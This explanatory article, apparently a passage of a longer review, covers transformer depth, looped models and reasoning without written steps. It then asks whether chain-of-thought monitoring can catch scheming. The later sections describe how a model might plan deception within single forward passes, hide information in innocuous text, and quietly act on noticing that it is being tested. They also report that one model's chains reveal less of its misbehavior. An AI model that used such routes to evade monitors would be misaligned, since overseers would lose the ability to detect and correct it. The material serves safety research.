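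Xu and Sato have formally compared written and hidden reasoning. Their results, as summarised by Zhou and Lu, depend on unproved assumptions. When the model is deterministic and its vectors may widen with the input, hidden loops use parallel computation more efficiently than written steps. Written chains do better at approximate counting and at drawing random samples, because the model picks tokens by chance and can produce a different chain on each run.

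### Sixty-four permutations

Multiplying 64 permutations of five cups takes 64 written steps if the chain of thought gives every running product. When He and colleagues trained networks to multiply 64 permutations from A5 in one pass, four layers were too few, but networks with eight layers got 89 percent right.

Filler can't add layers, but it can let each layer do more. Suppose each filler token stands for a guess about one cup's route through a block of four moves, consisting of where it starts and where it is after each of the first three moves. There are 5⁴, or 625, such guesses. Each token checks its guess against the actual moves, and exactly one guess survives for every starting position. The surviving guesses give the product of the block. The same trick then combines the blocks:

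| Rounds | Permutations combined at once | Filler tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | none |
| 3 | 4 | about 13,000 |
| 2 | 8 | about 3.5 million |
| 1 | 64 | about 5 × 10⁴⁴ |

For inputs of a fixed length, filler tokens can replace some depth, but the number needed quickly becomes absurdly large. This count assumes the best weights the model could have, and training might not produce them.

With loops, the same product takes six repetitions of a single layer. Saunshi and colleagues proved that one layer run ⌈log₂ n⌉ times can multiply n elements of any finite group by combining pairs in parallel. For 64 elements of A5, their formulas give a layer with two attention heads, vectors with 39 entries and a feed-forward network with 3,636 units. Reproducing the written chain step by step would take 64 loops and 64 blank tokens, so loops save steps only if the network learns the parallel method. A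 thousand permutations would need ten loops, so a network that always stops after six would fail to multiply them.

Replacing written tokens with hidden vectors does little to shorten the chain here if the vectors follow the same steps. The running product is one of 60 permutations, which fits in six bits, so the vector's extra capacity goes unused. A model that multiplies in one permutation per pass needs 64 vectors, the same as the number of written tokens. Four-layer networks can multiply in about 30 permutations per pass, and at that rate three vectors would be enough, though training might fail as it did with shortened written chains.

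### What leading models use

Geiping and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that looping a model's layers was "not currently the dominant paradigm" and that mainstream reasoning models did more computation by writing more tokens. Anyone can check whether a model with public weights loops its layers. DeepSeek V3, for example, runs each of its 61 layers once per token.

Outsiders can't tell from the output of closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini whether they use loops or hidden vectors. A looped model writes tokens like any other, and Zhou and Lu note that the length of its text doesn't necessarily reflect how much sequential computation produced it. Outsiders would need information from the developers to find out.

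Success on a task that looks serial would be weak evidence that a model loops its layers, because the task may have a parallel shortcut. For example, an ordinary network with 20 layers could in principle multiply a million permutations by combining neighboring results in pairs at each layer. Repeated squaring modulo a large number with secret factors would be a better test, because it has no known shortcut. If a model gave the result of thousands of squarings without writing any steps, that would be strong evidence of hidden repetition. Failure would be only weak evidence against a loop, since a looped model may never have learned the task.

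## Large language models answering without written steps

Without writing any steps, OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-6 Astra can solve competition mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could solve only problems that take up to about 6 minutes. The UK government's AI Security Institute published this result in December 2026 in a report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. The figures come from a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which explains that both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

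Nobody knows how much depth a typical competition problem needs, so these figures can't confirm or contradict the theorems about a single pass. They do show that a large model can now solve problems in one pass that a person would need many steps to work out.

### Measuring difficulty in human minutes

Ryan Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, had models answer easy mathematics problems at once and summarized the results as a time horizon. This is the time people need for problems that the model gets right half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) applies the idea to 37 benchmarks. On 31 of them the answer is a single token, so the model can't spread its work over several tokens of output. The researchers fitted a curve that is equivalent to

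$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{a}}$$

where P is the success rate on problems that take a person time t, h is the horizon, and a determines how quickly success falls as problems get longer.

For Astra, the fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours and a slope a of only 0.28. The curve is so flat that problems must become about 150 times shorter for success to rise from 50 to 80 percent, and small changes in the data move the horizon by hours. The benchmarks were too easy for a precise estimate. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of them, and few contained long problems.

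The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, made up of problems that take 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the horizon to 19 minutes, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly maxed out gave 9 minutes. Their overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes, in line with an earlier AISI estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. The 19-minute figure depends heavily on the assumed failures, and if Astra could solve some two-hour problems without written steps, the true horizon would be longer.

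The same researchers had put GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, at 3 minutes. From data up to April 2026, they had predicted that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra seems to have arrived years early. The range for GPT-5.5 runs from under a minute to 62 minutes, however, so the two estimates overlap. Scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence of a jump:

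| Benchmark, answered without written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups, up to 10 hops | 63% | 100% |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM1k) | 84% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Abstract grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

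Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. Its horizon was about 24 minutes on competition mathematics, a minute and a half on sudoku, and 15 seconds on KenKen, so a single pooled number leaves out most of the variation between benchmarks.

The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of the depth it requires. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes 400 digit products, which is 20 minutes of work at three seconds each, before any adding. Deng's internalized GPT-2 does the multiplication with 12 layers, so on that task a small model from 2019 has a horizon of well over 20 minutes. A shallow circuit is enough because many of the steps can be done in parallel. Chained lookups also need less depth than their number of steps suggests, because pointer doubling covers ten hops in four rounds. A KenKen puzzle takes a person much less time than the multiplication,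 but solving one can involve trying a number, following the consequences and backing up, which is harder to do in parallel.

When the researchers put 500 counting tokens after each competition problem, Astra's accuracy rose by another 12 percentage points. These filler tokens add width but no depth, so Astra already had enough depth to solve the extra problems and may have been limited by width instead.

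### Pretraining and loops

OpenAI researchers looked for the source of this ability in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). They found that models reason better without written steps when the base model, the one that comes out of pretraining on general text, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

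$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among eight equally likely tokens. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the LessWrong user draganover (2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation and called on all the leading companies to publish theirs.

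A plausible explanation is that pretraining already trains models to compute without writing out steps. The model has to predict each token in one forward pass, and ordinary text often skips steps. When a textbook goes straight from an equation to its solution, the model must either work out the solution inside its layers or remember it. Other texts show every step, so the training data resembles the mixed examples from which Tsilivis and colleagues' network learned parity. If so, large models internalize some chains of thought during pretraining, without anyone removing steps on purpose.

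Perplexity falls when a model gets more layers, more parameters or more data, so the correlation doesn't show which of these matters. More layers could help by adding depth, while more data might help just by adding facts to recall.

Wang and colleagues also found that some changes of architecture improve unwritten reasoning, which matters for interpreting Astra's scores. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Astra uses a looped transformer, so its results don't measure an ordinary single pass. If the number of loops is fixed, the theorems still apply, but the effective depth is greater than the number of layers. AISI's figures alone can't separate the effect of the loops from that of better pretraining. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.5 has the same problem, because the two models differ in many ways.

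### Erasing the chain on mathematics benchmarks

Researchers can let an open-weight model write its chain of thought and then delete the text. He et al. did this with three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and with Qwen3-32B. They tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder American contest. After editing the text in a model's thinking block, they forced the model to answer immediately.

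Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13 and 33 percent, with the largest model scoring highest. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. Four ways of erasing the chain gave results within 11 points of each other, so the choice of replacement mattered little.

The loss in score from answering without a chain stayed about the same across model sizes. He and colleagues infer that larger models solve more problems in one pass but that the number of problems that need a chain does not fall. The number holds, but the problems may differ. A larger model may solve in one pass some problems for which a smaller one needed a chain, and use a chain to solve others that the smaller one couldn't solve at all. The gap between the scores with and without a chain then stays constant even though some problems no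 longer need one.

He and colleagues also kept only the beginning of each chain. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, accuracy closely followed how often the answer had already appeared in the part they kept:

| Share of the chain kept | Answer already in the text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 13% |
| 50% | 38% | 33% |
| 75% | 68% | 60% |

The model seems to have gained little from a half-finished solution. It rarely completed the remaining work in one pass and succeeded mostly where it could copy.

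Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the sentence with the answer was still intact. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the whole chain, although the answer still appeared in 33 to 45 percent of the shuffled chains. He and colleagues attribute this to seriality, saying that the model would have to put the tokens back in order. A simpler explanation is that the shuffle destroyed the wording that marks a number as the answer. A chain for a competition problem contains dozens of numbers, and once these are shuffled, even a model with unlimited depth might be unable to identify the answer.

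These experiments measure how a particular model performs without text it normally relies on, not what it could be trained to do in a forward pass. The reasoning models have practised reading an answer off a long text, as had the small networks that He and colleagues trained with a chain of thought on addition modulo 60, a task that one pass can solve. Nobody trained the reasoning models to answer with filler in place of that text, so their remaining accuracy is a lower bound on what the same architecture could do.

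We don't know whether that bound is far from the truth. A direct test would internalize the chains and then compare scores on the same problems. The closest work is Deng and colleagues' study of grade-school word problems, in which internalization kept somewhat less than half of Mistral 7B's gain from written steps. That result is only weak evidence about problems as hard as those in AIME.

### Where written steps help

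Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, compared direct answers with written steps on a wider range of questions. The study tested three models without a built-in reasoning phase on 800 questions from each benchmark, except HumanEval, which has 164. The models could write at most 32 tokens for a direct answer (64 on MATH, 256 on HumanEval) and 2,048 with a chain of thought. The table gives accuracy without and with written steps.

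| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 23% → 91% | 14% → 74% | 40% → 94% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 17% → 84% | 5% → 63% | 32% → 87% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74% → 79% | 69% → 71% | 82% → 84% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 91% → 91% | 82% → 86% | 95% → 95% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74% → 46% | 52% → 61% | 62% → 85% |

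Written steps added 54 to 68 points on mathematics and at most 5 on the two multiple-choice tests. Kurtulush's prediction that the steps would hurt performance on multiple-choice questions, registered before most of the data came in, was wrong. The pattern agrees with Sprague and colleagues' earlier review of more than 100 papers. Kurtulush reports that they traced 95 percent of the gain on MMLU to questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

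HumanEval doesn't belong in a comparison of one forward pass with many, because writing a program takes dozens of tokens whether or not the model explains it first, and each line can build on the ones before. The smallest model's 29-point loss reflects the difference between explaining a program before writing it and writing it directly. Kurtulush does not explain the loss.

More informative is how accuracy changed with the number of steps in a problem. Kurtulush counted calculations in the model solutions for GSM8K and equations for MATH. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the results were:

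| Steps | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with chain | MATH, direct | MATH, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 98% | 46% | 88% |
| 2–3 | 54% | 95% | 31% | 88% |
| 4–6 | 18% | 92% | 22% | 85% |
| 7 or more | 7% | 93% | 15% | 83% |

With a chain, longer problems were hardly more difficult than short ones, so the steep decline in the direct answers reflects the difficulty of doing several steps at once, and not just the general difficulty of long problems. (The last GSM8K row is based on 14 problems, of which the model got one right.) Kurtulush reports a similar decline on HumanEval, but those numbers can't be right, because they average about 16 percent without a chain, while the study's overall score for the same model and condition is 62 percent.

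The decline is unlikely to come from a lack of layers, since this model has 64 and already struggles with four calculations. A model probably needs several layers to read a word problem and find the relevant numbers, and it may never have learned to pass a result from one calculation to the next inside its layers. GPT-5.5 and Astra scored much higher on the similar GSM1k, which suggests that 2024 models were far from any hard limit on problems of this length.

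The comparison also doesn't show why writing out steps helps. A written chain simultaneously gives the model more sequential steps, more total computation and a format it was trained to use. Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the additional steps from that of the additional computation.

### Complexity classes and benchmarks

Kurtulush calls GSM8K and MATH "P-complete" and places MMLU and ARC-Challenge in TC0. These labels are informal, because a complexity class describes how the difficulty of a problem grows with the length of its input, and a benchmark is a finite list of questions. A circuit of depth three can store the whole list with its answers, so in that sense every benchmark lies in AC0, however hard its questions are.

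GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, so assigning the benchmark a complexity class is meaningful only if we extend it to problems of any length. The class would depend on how we did that. If each step added or multiplied by one new number, the task would be in TC0. If both sides of an operation could be bracketed expressions, with arithmetic modulo a prime, the task would be NC1-complete. The problems would resemble general circuits, whose evaluation is P-complete, only if later steps kept reusing earlier results in many places. The existing problems don't determine which of these extensions is the natural one.

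The finer labels are less convincing. Kurtulush classifies ARC-Challenge as "sparse parity" and supports this with a proof that certain transformers can't compute parity. If the label were right, scores of 82 to 95 percent without written steps would be surprising. The benchmark's school science questions have little to do with parity, and most of them ask for a fact.

To check the labels, Kurtulush had another language model, Gemma 2 27B, classify 964 of the questions. Its labels matched the originals on 96 percent of the GSM8K questions, 59 percent of those from MMLU and 1.5 percent of those from ARC. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, overall agreement was 0.29, far below the 0.7 target set in advance. Kurtulush concludes that real benchmarks mix several kinds of task and relies only on the broader division into deep and shallow.

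Even that division adds little to the study's main statistic, a correlation of 0.66 between a benchmark's depth and its gain from written steps. The analysis has only two depth values, 4 for mathematics and programming and 1 for the multiple-choice tests, so the correlation shows only that the models gained more on the first group than on the second. The theorem that inspired the study, Chen and colleagues' bound on chains of table lookups, can't show that depth explains this difference, because it applies only to impossibly long prompts, and Kurtulush treats it as motivation.

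### Recalling the answer

A model that saw a question and its answer during training can give the answer at once without calculating it. Competition problems circulate online with their solutions, so a high score on them may partly reflect memory. Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness. When ARC-Challenge appeared in 2018, no system did significantly better than guessing. Kurtulush notes that today's scores could come from real knowledge, exposure to the questions, or both.

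For word problems, Kurtulush repeated the experiment on GSM-Symbolic, which keeps the structure of GSM8K problems but changes the names and numbers. The benefit of written steps stayed at 60 to 65 points, so memorized answers don't explain it. Without written steps, Qwen 2.5 32B's score fell from 40 to 30 percent, while the 7B model lost 4 points and Llama stayed level. Some of the 32B model's apparent calculation may have been recall, although the new numbers may also have been harder to work with. Changing the numbers also doesn't rule out that a model remembers the procedure for a familiar template and applies it to new values.

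Memorization is a less likely explanation for some of Astra's results. GSM1k consists of new problems written in the style of GSM8K to detect memorized answers, and a program can generate new chained lookups for every test. Astra's near-perfect scores on both suggest that it computes several dependent steps before its first token. Its 40-minute time horizon on competition mathematics could still reflect a mix of such computation and remembered theorems, tricks and solutions, because a time horizon doesn't separate them.

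## What could be planned without being written

Many AI safety researchers have found the limits on a single pass somewhat reassuring. If long reasoning has to go through written tokens, a model that plans a deception at length must leave text that someone can read.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, proposes that an automated monitor read a model's chain of thought and flag suspicious passages for blocking or review. The paper gives two reasons why this might work. A model may be unable to do the task without writing out its reasoning, or it may simply tend to write it out. Models that misbehaved have written things like "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", but Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this came from need and how much from habit. Further training could remove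 a habit, so only need offers anything like a guarantee that a model will write out its reasoning.

The argument from need has four steps:

1. The most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to outside computers, take long planning.
2. Long planning takes more sequential steps than one pass allows.
3. In a transformer, further sequential steps have to go through tokens.
4. People can understand those tokens, because the model learned to write from human text.

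Step 3 follows from how an ordinary transformer works. Step 2 rests partly on unproved conjectures and depends on the model's depth. Steps 1 and 4 are empirical claims, and Korbak and colleagues treat them as such. They call it an open question whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning, and claim only that people can read the chain "by default". They also accept that a chain might show harmless reasoning while the incriminating reasoning happens inside the layers without being written.

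### Opaque serial depth

The theorems about fixed depth concern inputs of growing length and give no number for a particular model. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, supplied one at Google DeepMind. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do between readable points. They treat all the passes that produce an answer as one large circuit and mark some of its nodes as readable. For an ordinary language model, these are the prompt and every token it writes. Each readable node is then a function f of other readable nodes, with depth

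$$\mathrm{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\;\max_{P\in C}\;\mathrm{length}(P)$$

Here C ranges over circuits that compute f, and P over the paths through C from input to output. A gate may combine two numbers with an operation such as addition or multiplication, or apply a simple function to one number. The circuits' size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, which rules out giant lookup tables. The model's opaque serial depth is the largest depth of any readable node.

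Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues compute an upper bound on its depth from the network as built. Their algorithm follows every path from one readable node to the next and adds up the operations along it. A sum of n numbers counts as log₂ n steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs. In a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output, the first hidden layer takes 2 steps, one to multiply and one to apply its activation function. The second takes 4, because it also needs two steps to add four numbers. The output takes 3, one to multiply and two to add, so the depth is at most 9.

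For Google's Gemma 3 models, reading T tokens, they found these bounds:

| Model | Bound by hand | At maximum length | Automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Longer inputs barely matter. Doubling T adds 20 steps to the largest model's 11,662.

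Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refined the measure at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the Gemma table. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and S tokens of text, the depth is roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

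With 60 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072, this gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. They report that no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

In the example, 78 of the 86 steps per layer (including 9 from the formula's constant 17) just add numbers together inside matrix multiplications and attention, so thousands of steps do not amount to thousands of thoughts. The figure also does not limit the length of an argument that a person would need to write down, because a network that combines results in pairs can cover a very long argument in a few layers. The measure works well for comparing designs. An ordinary transformer has the same opaque depth whether it writes ten tokens or a million, while a model that feeds back a hidden vector a thousand times has a thousand times the depth of one pass.

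Internalization doesn't change a model's opaque serial depth, as Sheffield and colleagues point out. A model that once wrote 246 tokens to multiply two numbers and now writes none has the same depth as before. A low depth therefore limits how much serial work can disappear from the text, but it doesn't show how much shallow work has already disappeared.

### Stored vectors only feed upward

A language model keeps vectors from earlier tokens in a cache, which it reads when processing later tokens. An ordinary transformer can't use this cache to keep extending its unwritten reasoning from token to token, as a three-layer example shows.

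Suppose each layer can do one step of a computation in which every step needs the result of the last. At the first token, layer 1 does step 1, layer 2 does step 2 and layer 3 does step 3. At the second token, layer 3 can read the result of step 2, which layer 2 stored at the first token, but this only lets it repeat step 3. Step 4 needs the result of step 3, which only a fourth layer could read. The same is true at the thousandth token.

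| Steps completed in sequence by | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, nothing useful written | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Each layer also reads its own previous output | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1,002 |
| Layer 1 also reads layer 3's previous output | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary transformer, each result written as a token | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3,000 |

The second row is a recurrent network. *Opaque serial depth*, an online explainer, draws its longest path as a zigzag up and across, with a length of about L + T for L layers and T tokens. Some recurrent layers, including those in Mamba, have a shortcut that makes their true depth much smaller. The third row reaches the same depth as written steps but produces no text.

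The cache still allows a good deal of planning that is never written down. If layer 2 computes at the first token that a prompt looks like a test, layer 3 can use that result at every later token, so the model could act on it through a whole conversation without mentioning it. In a 60-layer model, later tokens have 40 layers left in which to build on a result from layer 20. They can also combine results from thousands of earlier positions at once. A model doesn't have to store an intention if each pass can work it out again from the same prompt.

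No bound in terms of layers and tokens would apply to a model whose memory persisted between conversations and held vectors instead of text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the model could read this memory, process it further and write it back, over and over.

### A deceptive choice may need few steps

Korbak and colleagues expect planning ahead and avoiding detection to take extended reasoning. But a model can do harm with a decision that takes hardly any reasoning, and a single wrong action can do more damage as people trust models with more important work.

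Long tasks don't necessarily help the monitor either. An agent that works on a program for hours writes a long chain of thought containing the serial reasoning the job requires. But if deciding whether to do the job honestly takes only a few steps, the agent can decide within a single forward pass at any point, and the theory doesn't require that decision to appear in the text.

The reply is that sustaining a deception is harder than making a single deceptive choice. The model must stay consistent with what it said before and anticipate checks while doing the work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite some evidence for this from 2025 tests, in which models that needed a chain of thought to do a task struggled to do it well while evading a monitor. But *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes a more recent finding by OpenAI that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra model contains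 less incriminating information about the model's misbehavior than those of earlier models. That could mean that more of the relevant reasoning now fits into one pass, or that the model mentions it less often out of habit, and the finding alone doesn't show which.

### A plan may come from training

Opaque serial depth measures the computation in a model's run. Sheffield and colleagues exclude training because including it would give every model an enormous depth. Each training update carries information from the top layers back to the bottom ones, and training applies a great many updates in sequence. The weights can therefore store the result of a search that needs far more serial steps than one forward pass allows, and the model can retrieve that result in only a few steps.

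A chess player who has memorized an opening can immediately play moves that took others decades to work out. Similarly, a model could follow a strategy that training had favored without ever planning it. The player has to start calculating when the opponent leaves the memorized lines, and defenders of the argument can reply that a model would also have to calculate in an unfamiliar situation. But adapting a general strategy to new details may take only a few steps, and no one has measured how many deception would require.

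Sheffield and colleagues raise a related worry about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. A shallow model might pick up skills from a much deeper one that it could not have developed by itself, so they want companies to disclose when they use a deep model as a teacher, even if the student is shallow.

### Readable tokens are an assumption

The theorems of He and colleagues show that the content of a chain matters on serial tasks, but they don't require people to be able to read it. Mathematically, a token is one choice from a vocabulary, and any consistent use of the choices would work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer can in theory hide information in ordinary-looking text so well that nobody could detect it.

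They expect readable chains because pretraining rewards a model for using words as people do, so a private code would have to develop later, under some pressure that favors it. Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model little reason to keep its chain readable, and Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such training made models drift from legible English. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that pretraining still shapes the chain more than this later training does.

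*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the chain may lack the relevant information, the chain may contain it in a form readers can't follow, or the monitor may misjudge a clear statement. Better monitors can help with the last two, but they can't recover information missing from the chain. The paper also reports that training a model to be monitorable improved its monitorability, but leaves open how well the gains survive further training. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes tests that are easy to run for both legibility and coverage, meaning whether the text includes the reasoning behind the answer.

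The choice of what counts as readable can affect a depth figure more than anything else. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole stretch of text and refines it in up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) puts its opaque serial depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can interpret what passes between rounds. If they can't, it is roughly 48 times as deep, or about a third of that in normal use, when the model stops after 12 to 16 rounds. Sheffield and colleagues treat what passes between rounds as unreadable, because it includes hidden vectors as well as the draft. They count tokens that started out as human language as readable, even if later training garbles them, so they don't have to judge legibility case by case. A company can apply this rule before it trains a model, but a low figure then doesn't guarantee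 that anyone will understand the text.

### Loops and shared caches

All of this assumes an ordinary transformer. Looping layers a fixed number of times multiplies the depth of a pass, which raises the bound without removing it. Several safety researchers objected after reports in September that Astra loops some of its layers. According to Kahn (2026) in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the first report by saying that monitoring might get harder, but for reasons that don't depend on such architectural changes. Some of the critics Kahn cites worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

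Pachocki also said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think this leaves room for a two- or threefold increase over the models just before Astra, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. Doubling the depth doubles the number of repeated squarings a network can do, but it squares the number of permutations an ideal network can multiply together, because that network combines results in pairs.

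How a looped model stores its vectors may matter more than how often it loops. In *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, the LessWrong user MBaert (2026) examined an option that Geiping and colleagues describe for their looped model, in which different repetitions share space in the cache. With ten repetitions and five slots, the sixth repetition overwrites what the first one stored. At the next token, the first repetition reads a result from the sixth. Each token adds about five repetitions to the longest path, so a thousand tokens of filler could support some 5,000 repetitions in sequence. This is a milder version of the third row in the three-layer table. MBaert argues that OpenAI's statement rules this out only if the stated depth covers the whole run rather than one token. There is no public evidence that Astra works this way.

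MBaert also tested models on long lists of small calculations without written reasoning. Astra managed about four times as many steps as the next best OpenAI model and seven times as many as GPT-4. These gaps are larger than a twofold difference in depth would produce if each step took a fixed number of layers. However, Astra exploited statistical regularities in some of the tasks, and its lead was about threefold on versions designed to prevent this. Better training could also produce such a gap by teaching a model to use layers that an older one wasted, so the scores aren't enough to determine the design.

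In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) varied the number of loops in two small open models. When the models were told to conceal what had influenced them, more loops made their chains of thought less informative on three of eight tasks and made little difference on the others. Looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

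### Which parts of scheming fit into one pass

Scheming means pretending to share the aims of one's overseers while secretly pursuing others. It consists of several tasks, and they differ in how much serial work they seem to need. The theory rules out unbounded serial work in one pass and permits any shallow computation, however wide. Nobody has defined these tasks precisely enough to prove anything about them, so every row here is a conjecture by analogy with problems that theorists have studied:

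| Part of scheming | Rounds it probably needs | In one pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a situation resembles a test | few | yes |
| Recalling a learned rule for such situations | few | yes |
| Comparing a few options k moves ahead | about k | yes, for small k |
| Tracking who knows what after n events | about log n or fewer | probably, even for large n |
| Finding a new, long plan with uncertain outcomes | grows with the plan | not beyond some unknown length |

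To notice that it is being tested, a model mostly has to add up clues, such as an artificial setting or an oddly convenient opportunity. Attention can gather these clues all at once from anywhere in a long prompt. Adding them up is close to counting, which transformers do well.

Weighing consequences takes more depth, but perhaps not much. Suppose a model considers three options, three possible reactions to each, and so on for three moves on each side. That makes 3⁶, or 729, sequences. A circuit can evaluate all of them in parallel and then work backwards in six rounds, choosing either the best option or the most likely reaction in each round. Six rounds could well fit into a model with dozens of layers. With ten choices at every point there would be a million sequences, and the model would probably run out of width before it ran out of depth.

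For long plans, Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis on Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to one of several situations with known probabilities. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of logarithmic depth can find the best plan in every such process. Brown-Cohen's group infers that a neural network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. That is plausible, but the theorem is about finding the best plan in the hardest cases, and a schemer needs only a good enough plan. If every action had only one possible outcome, planning would amount to finding a path through a network of n situations, which takes only about log n rounds.

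Trained models already have some of the skills that unwritten planning would need. GPT-6 Astra solves most chess puzzles without written steps, although it may recognise many of the patterns rather than work out the moves. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, it also improved clearly on causal reasoning and on Sally-Anne tests, which ask what someone believes after missing an important event. Deceiving someone involves both skills, although these tests don't measure deception itself.

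Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers concluded in November that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), a developer who rests a safety case on monitoring would have to show that a model can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone. The available evidence gives a lower and an upper bound on what a model can do without writing its reasoning down, and the two are far apart. Tests of unwritten reasoning give only a lower bound because better training or prompting might bring out more. Opaque serial depth gives an upper bound, but at several thousand elementary steps it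 is far too high to rule out a plan that is only a few moves long.
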